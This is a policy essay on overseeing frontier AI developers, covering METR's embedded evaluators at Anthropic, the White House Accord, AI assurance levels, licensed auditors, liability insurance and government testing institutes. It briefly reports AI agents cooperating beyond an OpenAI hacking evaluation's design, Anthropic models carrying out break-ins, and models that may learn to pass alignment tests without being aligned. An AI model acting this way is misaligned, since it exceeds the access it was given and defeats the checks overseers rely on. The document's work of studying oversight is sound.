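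The evaluators in this plan would check that a company was following its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A company that agrees to limit how fast it improves its models cannot see whether its rivals are doing the same, because most of the relevant work happens on their private computers. If every company had evaluators inside, they could report to all the companies whether each was keeping its promise. If only Anthropic has them, they can only show that Anthropic is keeping its promise, so most of their value for this purpose depends on the other companies joining.

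*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports favourable first reactions from two competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei is proposing rules while running the company that is currently ahead. A rule that slows everyone down equally does tend to favour the leader. That is a good reason to be wary of letting Anthropic set the industry's pace, but a much weaker one against letting outsiders into Anthropic, since the first company to do so takes on burdens that its rivals avoid.

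On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) adds that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

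The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

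Amodei later overstated the similarity when he wrote that the Accord advocated steps like his own. A company can hire an external auditor without giving anyone a desk, a laptop or access to an unfinished model. It could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that starts work in the spring and reads only what the company sends it.

### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to outsiders and lets them publish their conclusions. Anthropic says these outsiders need to be experts and independent, which includes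 holding no shares in the company they evaluate.

The team has six members. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that they have laptops issued by Anthropic, space in its offices, and internal tools roughly equivalent to those its own risk assessment teams use. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

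METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has given up the right to veto them, which it had held over METR's review of the February section on automated research. It can still require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed. However, METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of research speed, published three weeks later, so the narrow categories apparently did not apply to everything METR wrote that autumn.

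Companies often keep secret projects from most of their own staff. If Anthropic kept one from its risk teams, METR's team would probably not see it either, and might not know it existed.

Сизов describes in some detail what METR may publish, but does not mention what Anthropic may refuse to show, how long the arrangement lasts or how much notice either side must give. Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily and by itself. Unless a contract prevents it, either party can presumably end the arrangement at any time.

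Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, which has a contract for embedded evaluation. Anthropic is also in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in.

### What the other companies have agreed to

OpenAI has accepted outside scrutiny several times, but for limited periods. It took part in the Frontier Risk Report, let two outsiders attack its monitoring systems for three weeks, and signed the Accord. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators. None of these steps commits OpenAI to a permanent team with employee-like access, which Amodei proposed and Altman welcomed.

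Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the Accord, but of these only Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report pilot. METR says it has also piloted risk assessments with Amazon.

The gap between Anthropic and the other companies may be temporary. Companies could choose to give the auditors due by 31 December close to an employee's access, and METR has said it would like to repeat its attack exercises elsewhere. For now, whether outsiders can routinely see a leading company's unfinished models depends on the company.

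### Whether six people are enough

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied to Amodei's essay within days in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges answers "No," arguing that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. The complaint about independence rests largely on METR's social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges also thinks the proposal looks suspiciously like an attempt to evade oversight. The terms Anthropic announced a month later make that hard to believe, because Anthropic gave up its veto, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would have had little reason to do.

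The staffing objection is stronger. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, so a team of six is a large commitment. If all six signatories of the Accord wanted a team that size, they would need 36 people, more than METR's whole technical staff.

Whether six people are enough at Anthropic depends on what they are supposed to do. One person can find a fault in three weeks, as the exercise in March showed. Amodei's list of duties includes verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, which is a much larger job because the evaluators have to check everywhere a breach could occur. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and runs AI agents around the clock. Six people could not read all the agents' records themselves, so they would have to rely on samples, Anthropic's search tools or other AI systems, each of which could miss something.

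Some of this is a matter of money, and METR now has more. In late 2025 it said each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. By August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic's answer is partly to bring in more evaluators, and a specialist such as SecureBio can cover subjects METR would otherwise have to learn. Hiring more people would therefore answer much of this objection, if the evaluators can find them. That may be slow, because few people outside the leading companies understand how those companies train their models.

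Adding more people would not improve the methods. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A few weeks before the arrangement began, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders could usefully verify companies' commitments, but that the science does not yet support the talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and a good score on a company's alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

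Accountants can check a company's books because they agree on what correct books look like. METR's six evaluators have no comparable standard for checking Anthropic, and adding more evaluators would not supply one. They can establish facts, such as whether a monitor was running on a given day or whether a model had internet access, but they can only offer an informed judgement of how dangerous the models are. The public will often have to take that judgement on trust because the evidence is secret. Cotra warns against this, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Embedding gives evaluators much more evidence, but the public sees it only if the company agrees to release it.

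### Access that the company can take back

Gyges's other main objection is that METR can work inside Anthropic only with the company's permission. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach of allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

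Throwing METR out would embarrass Anthropic, because Amodei named METR in his essay, Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly, and journalists would ask why six people had lost their access. In this respect the arrangement improves on the Frontier Risk Report, which a company could leave without anyone noticing. But Anthropic could limit what the evaluators see without throwing them out. Staff could answer questions slowly, or move a sensitive project to a system that the evaluators cannot open. The risk of losing access can also influence evaluators who keep it. METR has admitted that its need for good relations influenced the pilot, and a permanent team has more to lose than a visitor who stays for a month.

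METR was calling for formal commitments on access, not just goodwill, well before this arrangement. After the pilot, it said that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. Anthropic addresses this mostly through the publication terms. If METR can publish without permission and criticise the redactions, Anthropic cannot easily hide a bad finding once METR has made it. These terms address the risk of censorship well, but they do little about the risk that METR will never see the evidence.

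A contract could go further by fixing a minimum term and a notice period, listing the kinds of material that Anthropic may withhold, and letting METR publish the number of requests that Anthropic had refused. Sudden withdrawal would then be a breach, and quiet obstruction would show up in the published count. These terms would be little burden to Anthropic if it means to keep its promise, and it would be odd to refuse them.

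Even a good contract would expire, and METR would then have to negotiate the next one with a company that could choose another evaluator. If Anthropic broke the contract early, METR would have to decide whether to sue a company whose cooperation it needs for its other work. Having several evaluators would not solve this, because Anthropic could drop the most critical one and still truthfully say that independent evaluators work in its offices. A contract with Anthropic would also have no effect on a competitor that never invites evaluators in.

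Amodei seems to accept that voluntary access is not enough for the industry as a whole. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a law on the most advanced AI. Neither more staff nor a better contract can answer the objection to voluntary access, but a law would if it required companies to admit evaluators and did not let the companies choose or dismiss them.

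## Licensed private auditors and liability insurers

A law requiring AI companies to admit evaluators would work only if there were enough competent evaluators. METR is too small to staff every leading company, and no professional body yet decides who else is qualified. Some people therefore want to build a profession of private AI auditors who work to common standards, as accountants do. Others would give the task to insurers, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk.

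### The case for a profession

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest plan for such a profession. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's policy chief, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes these audits. His co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, though not every author endorses every part of the plan.

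Each outside evaluation now has its own confidential contract, and the developer can influence when the work happens, what it covers and what the public learns. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts and methods so that readers can compare companies' results. They also expect that an auditor with several clients could carry good safety practices from one to the next, and that governments would not have to employ all the experts themselves. In their view, careful developers could also prove that they are careful, whereas today a careless rival can make the same promises at lower cost.

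The plan also depends on companies wanting audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Brundage thinks large businesses may demand audits before buying AI, and insurers or investors could apply pressure too. That would help with products, but a model kept for a company's own research has no customers to ask for an audit. Brundage and colleagues admit that market pressure may be weak on developers that sell little or nothing. They suggest that governments insist on audits when buying AI for health or defence, and they consider a general legal requirement without settling on one.

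### Why the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because a correct finding about one part can give a false picture of the rest. They call this mistake an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

An auditor may examine a company's public model while the company runs a riskier one elsewhere. For example, an audit of Claude Mythos 5 would have missed the more capable Model 2, which Anthropic planned to use only internally. A model may also become riskier after the audit if engineers give it a new tool or loosen a filter. Combining parts that are safe on their own can also create risk. OpenAI designed its hacking evaluation for single agents, but the agents found a way to cooperate. A company may also protect its public service well but store the model carelessly, and a thief who copies the model gets it without any of the safeguards.

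To avoid these errors, the auditor would look at the models, the software around them, the computing hardware, and how people in the company make decisions. Hardware records are especially useful for AI that helps build its successors. If a large block of computing time matches no project the auditor knows about, the company may be training a model it has not disclosed.

### Four levels of assurance

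A three-week audit and a three-year audit can reach the same reassuring conclusion, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that tell readers how much the auditor was able to check. Their estimates date from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Length of the work | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
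| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, given large investment |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, given large investment |

The cost estimates may already be too low. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 of AI processing alone.

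At AAL-1 the auditor studies one AI system and can send requests to several versions of the model, read the model's chain of thought and switch some safety filters on and off. The auditor also gets an organisation chart, a few internal documents and written statements from staff, and takes these largely on trust, including what they say about training. This is enough to rule out glaring problems, such as a dangerous ability that standard tests would reveal, but not abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed models or deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits at this level.

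At AAL-2, the auditor also gets partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one in use. It can expose carelessness, cherry-picked results and rules that staff do not follow, but it has to assume that its samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

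At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years and may examine any model, process or decision. Monitoring software tracks training runs and the use of computing power, an oversight body reads the unredacted reports, and somebody other than the audited company pays for the audit. Most attempts at concealment should fail, including attempts to hide a major training run. The auditors still have to trust that the monitoring software works, that nobody tampered with the chips before delivery, and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

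AAL-4 is designed for a company that may be trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, the hardware keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and whistleblowers can earn rewards. These measures should reveal even fairly small hidden training runs. The remaining risks are a trick nobody has thought of or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as a safety agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

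The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-2 now looks achievable where a company cooperates, since METR's team at Anthropic already has much of the access that AAL-2 requires. The team's access falls short of AAL-3 because the team has no known right to examine projects that Anthropic hides from its own risk staff.

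Some of the technology for the upper levels is improving. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes an August 2026 test in which AVERI evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer. The enclave kept AVERI from seeing the model and Google from seeing the test questions. Earlier trials of the technique used only small models that were not in commercial service. But AVERI knew which model it was testing, and finding a model that a company has not disclosed is much harder.

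### An example: the pace of research

Suppose a developer claims, "Our AI does not yet double the pace of our research."

An AAL-1 auditor could try the model on research tasks and read the developer's argument. If the model failed at routine engineering, the developer's claim would be believable. If it did well, the auditor would learn much less, because the speed-up also depends on how staff use the model and what else slows their work. The auditor could find faults in the reasoning, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey in February. But the figures on pace would come from the developer, so the auditor could say only that it had found nothing to contradict the claim.

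An AAL-2 auditor could read the individual survey answers, redo the calculation and compare a sample of research projects with the company's records. It would have a good chance of noticing selective wording. METR could see how close Anthropic was to a doubling because it had the private version of the August risk report. An AAL-2 auditor could report that the company had made the measurements it described and that the sampled projects were consistent with the claim, but it could not rule out that a team outside the sample was using a stronger model and moving much faster.

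An AAL-3 auditor would follow all major training runs and could rule out hidden runs above an agreed size, but might miss smaller ones. The auditor could also track the pace from month to month and notice when a claim that had been true no longer was. An AAL-4 auditor should find even fairly small hidden runs and could be confident that the records were genuine. That would matter if companies or countries had agreed to keep the pace below a doubling, since the developer would then have a strong reason to falsify its records.

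All of these auditors would have to estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was very uncertain. Higher levels remove lies and omissions from the evidence, but they don't improve the method for making the estimate. If AI had actually sped up the research by a factor of 1.9, two honest AAL-4 auditors could still disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold. For a developer that is honest but too optimistic, an AAL-2 audit would probably find most of what any audit can find. The upper levels are worth their cost when a developer has a good reason to cheat.

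### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

An assurance level means little if anyone can call themselves an auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Audit firms could earn accreditation through their staff's qualifications and their quality controls. People without a certificate could still do limited technical jobs under a lead auditor. The lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit and own no shares in the company being audited. They also propose extra training for academics, because there are too few auditors and many researchers already have most of the technical skills.

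Auditors would also need some legal protection. A small firm could not survive a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after a critical report, so it might avoid auditing the riskiest developers. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who follow good practice while keeping someone liable for any harm.

Somebody would also have to check the auditors' work. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay more than the government does, but the government would have to approve its standards. The body could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It could check an audit by giving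 a second auditor the same access and comparing their conclusions.

The signatories of the White House Accord are due to hire external auditors by 31 December, so the question of who audits the AI auditors has become urgent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises it and sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from strict entry rules, but her question is the right one. In September the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also called for a new body to accredit and fund evaluators.

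Financial inspectors can check an audit against detailed accounting rules, but an AI board would have to write its rules while the technology changed. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals general and let the methods change. That avoids outdated rules, but a board will find it harder to punish an auditor for missing a general goal than for skipping a required test.

### Regulatory markets

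Even a well-run profession needs a standard to audit against. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose that governments decide what counts as safe enough and private firms work out how to achieve it. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry bodies have the skill but no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. They first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

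Under their scheme, a government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, and every developer must pay one of them for oversight. Developers may switch, so the regulators compete on price and efficiency. A regulator that fails to deliver the required outcome can lose its licence, which is meant to stop regulators from competing on leniency.

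In Hadfield and Clark's example about biological weapons, the government announces a date by which developers must hire a licensed red-teaming firm, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts licenses firms whose work justifies high confidence that the model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. At first the panel judges for itself what "high confidence" means and re-examines the firms often. With experience, it can add more precise requirements or numerical limits.

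The scheme works better for cars than for AI that builds its own successors. Officials can count car accidents, but they hope to prevent even one AI catastrophe, and years without one would not prove that a regulator was doing its job. The panel would have to judge the firms' methods directly, which takes much of the expertise that governments are said to lack.

The nonprofit Fathom promotes a related scheme in which a government licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify developers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the scheme as one that developers join voluntarily to gain public trust and "legal clarity". Stan reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify such verifiers by 2028. Congress is considering related ideas.

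Fathom wants the verifiers to test AI products themselves. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article in the Washington Examiner, compares verification to a crash test and distinguishes it from an audit of whether a company kept its word. A company could not pass such a test by setting itself easy rules. But an AI product, unlike a car, can change within weeks of the test, and a product test would miss a model that the company never releases.

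Legal protection for certified developers is the riskiest part of these schemes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Brundage and colleagues also warn against giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits.

### Checking a company against its own rules

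A more modest approach is to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this a compliance review, as distinct from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. When they wrote, 12 companies had published frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and G42, had promised to commission compliance reviews.

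Such reviews could vary widely. In the least thorough version, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the developer announces that a review took place but doesn't have to delay anything until the result is known. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts inspect the developer's systems every year, the public gets a summary, and the developer delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. The least thorough version would give the public almost no information, since a developer that failed could make the same announcement as one that passed.

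During a good review, employees sometimes tell the reviewer about problems they have not reported to their managers. A review can also create new dangers. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to break into data belonging to the bank Capital One.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, would also start with the companies' own promises rather than fixed government standards. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he argues that nobody yet knows the best safeguards for automated AI research, that more advanced AI will change what is possible, and that rules written today would probably make safety worse. He would leave the developers in charge but have private experts verify their claims. He cites a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Within a day of its release, an activist group accused OpenAI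 of breaking California law by not following its own safety policy. There was no trusted body to settle the matter, so people argued about it online.

Ball is probably right that officials would struggle to write detailed technical rules for a field that changes this fast. But if auditors check only a company's own promises, the company decides how strict the audit is. When Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in 2026, a compliance reviewer would have started checking against the new wording. Ball expects private verifiers to help develop common standards over time, and he lists ways they could fail, including capture by the industry and box-ticking.

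A small group of people is behind these proposals. Ball co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, advises AVERI without pay, is affiliated with Fathom, and holds a small stake in the AI Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI insurance. Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company also fund AVERI. The arguments should be judged on their merits, but agreement among these groups is weaker evidence than if the groups were unconnected.

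### Making the insurer pay

An auditor that wrongly calls a developer safe may lose its reputation or licence, but it does not pay for the damage. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil says he thinks these penalties are too weak when developers choose and pay the auditors. Weil is a law professor, another co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and a fellow of the Institute for Law and AI, which republished his essay. He wants the law to require AI developers to carry liability insurance.

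The insurer would promise to pay for harm the developer causes to others. It would lose money on claims if it set the premium too low and lose the customer if it set the premium too high, so it would have reason to assess the risk accurately, keep monitoring the developer after signing the contract, and demand repairs as a condition of cover. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to decide which models were safe.

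Weil objects that licensing auditors does not solve the problem, because the government would need expertise to catch lenient auditors, and it turned to private auditors because it lacked that expertise. This overstates the difficulty, since rechecking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than doing them all. But those experts would still have to be very good, and their work could antagonize very powerful companies.

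Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical goods. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but he thinks the system still works because people who buy a kettle want it to be safe, since they are usually the ones it would hurt. By contrast, an AI system that attacks a stranger's computers may not harm its owner.

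Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Cristian Trout (2025) explains that insurance can still reduce harm overall when the insured had too little reason to be careful to begin with. For example, a fireproof house also protects the neighbours, but its owner gains nothing from protecting them. A company that insures the whole street does gain, so it has more reason to pay for fireproofing. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company and has an interest in the answer, though the reasoning is sound.

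The scheme also depends on the courts. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably will not work without liability. If victims cannot win their cases, insurers have nothing to pay and little reason to carry out inspections.

### Losses too large to insure

Weil regards enormous losses as the hardest problem. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and accepts that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Any insurer would go bankrupt after paying a small part of that, so it has little reason to include the rest in its premium, and it has no more at stake in the worst disasters than a paid auditor does.

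Weil's main reply is that the same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters. Better containment of AI agents would reduce ordinary hacking claims and make it harder for a much more dangerous system to escape. For losses too large for an insurer to cover, he suggests making all leading developers pay a share when one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds that developers might then watch one another more closely and set up a joint insurance fund, as many large law firms have. Weil would also require insurers to publish their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. He wants courts to award extra damages after near misses and would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not cover.

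AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes another option, the catastrophe bond. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined type of catastrophe occurs, the investors lose their money, which goes towards the damage. The money remains available even if the developer goes bankrupt, but it is limited to what investors were willing to risk.

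The argument about shared precautions is convincing for security and containment, but weaker for AI that speeds up its own development. Nobody can sue a company just for doing research twice as fast, so an insurer would raise the premium only if it expected the speed to lead to claims it would have to pay. Many of the worst outcomes would be too large for an insurer to cover. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to work mainly for the everyday risks of using AI, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

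### Risks with no claims history

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and advanced AI has caused few large ones. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before they had a record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can charge more when they have little evidence about a risk, which would also give developers a reason to share information. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, though on a much smaller scale than Weil has in mind.

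Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. It took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, and even then insurers could not properly check their customers' security, so they priced the risk but did little to reduce it. Insurers now have the same difficulty with AI, because they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. The paper argues that policies covering billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, though that may be too late if AI research keeps accelerating.

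Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that insurers practise for an AI disaster through an exercise like the one the US government runs for terrorism. Since the September 11 attacks, the government has shared the cost of extreme terrorism losses with insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and the whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster could spread much further than most terrorist attacks.

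This exercise would be cheap and worth trying. It would help a government decide how much cover to require and how much of the loss it might have to bear itself. But it would estimate only the cost of a given disaster, and an insurer also needs to know the likelihood to set a premium. Somebody would still have to examine the developer to estimate that likelihood.

Weil proposes that insurers write one-year policies covering whole companies and reassess the risk whenever a developer starts a major training run or its models exceed the capabilities already tested. An insurer can do that only if it knows about these changes, and a developer training a secret model for its own use might not tell it. Weil accepts that an insurer might hire an independent firm to do the evaluation. That firm would need the same access as any other auditor, but it would report to an insurer that loses money when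 the assessment is wrong.

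## Government evaluators and the laws on independent testing

An insurer can charge a developer more for hiding a training run, but it cannot inspect the developer's premises. METR can do so only if the company allows it. A government can give someone the legal right to inspect, and some people think it should also employ the inspectors.

### The case for public evaluators

The greatest advantage of public evaluators is that a law can force companies to let them in. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the hacking incidents of 2026 only because the companies disclosed them. This is slightly too strong for the break-in at Hugging Face, whose own security team had noticed suspicious activity. But it holds for the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which were discovered only because the company searched its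 own records. An inspector with a legal right to the records could have ordered that search.

Companies that cooperate with outside evaluators still limit their access. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR spent 11 weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic without unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR can only ask for more access, whereas a public inspector could treat a refusal as an offence. METR also admits that it protected its working relationships with companies during its pilot with four of them, which an inspector would not have to do. A law that made refusal an offence would also cover companies that never invite evaluators in.

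Governments also hold secrets that testers need. To judge whether a model would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know which details are dangerous, and those details are classified. Anthropic therefore turned to the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test what Claude could reveal about nuclear weapons. Companies also have somewhat less reason to fear showing federal officials their training methods, because American law makes it a crime for those officials to leak trade secrets.

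Finally, somebody has to decide how much risk the public should bear. Voters can remove a government that decides badly, but they have no such power over a company or METR. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups made a version of this argument in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups called on Congress to let the government set binding safety standards. They also called for mandatory, independent audits, with more examination of models before companies use them internally.

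However, the coalition did not insist that civil servants carry out the audits. A law could give private auditors a right of entry, so the need for access is not a decisive reason to use public employees. The better reasons are that they can handle classified information, can report findings directly to officials with power to act, and do not depend on the industry for their next contract.

### How resident bank supervisors work

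Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside large banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury, keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks year-round. The Federal Reserve has similar teams for the companies that own those banks.

Each team plans which parts of the bank to examine that year. Its members read internal reports, meet managers, and check samples of the bank's loans and the computer models it uses to estimate risk. The law lets them examine all of the bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. They grade the bank from 1 to 5 on matters such as its capital and management. When they find a problem, they record it formally and expect the bank to fix it. If the bank doesn't, the regulator can issue a binding order, impose a fine, remove executives or stop the bank from growing.

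The Federal Reserve used this last power against Wells Fargo in 2018, after the bank's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. It barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its controls. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025.

Much of this carries over to AI companies. Like banks, they can take on new risks within weeks, hold most of the evidence about those risks, and can harm people who never did business with them. The Wells Fargo case is also a precedent for limiting the pace of AI development. The Federal Reserve only had to show that the bank was too badly run to be allowed to grow, not that it was about to collapse.

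But the Federal Reserve could enforce that limit by checking a number in the bank's accounts, and no such number exists for an AI system's capability. Bank examiners also have detailed rules on capital, a long history of bank failures to learn from, and many banks to compare. AI evaluators have only a handful of companies to compare and no agreed level of safety. A bank needs a charter and deposit insurance, which the authorities can take away, whereas no American statute requires a licence to train a model. The authorities can also sell a failed bank over a weekend and repay its depositors, but nobody has a similar procedure for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

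Bank supervisors often fail even with these advantages. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had all the access they needed, but Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, concluded in a review that they had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had done too little about the problems they found. A 2009 review for the New York Federal Reserve by David Beim of Columbia University found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised.

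Evaluators with a legal right of entry could therefore still come to favor the AI company they inspect, even though it could not throw them out. American law bars senior bank examiners from taking a job at a bank they examined until a year after they leave the regulator. AI evaluators would need at least as strict a rule, because the companies they inspect can offer them several times a government salary.

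### The British and American institutes

The two best-known government evaluators have nothing like a bank examiner's powers. Both rely on voluntary agreements with developers.

Britain founded its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give it models to test, often before release.

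In April 2026 the institute published an evaluation of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded company. But the evaluation gave the public an outside measurement of a model that few people could try, which was possible only because Anthropic had supplied the model to the institute.

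The American government evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Department of Commerce. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The agreements let it test models before and after release.

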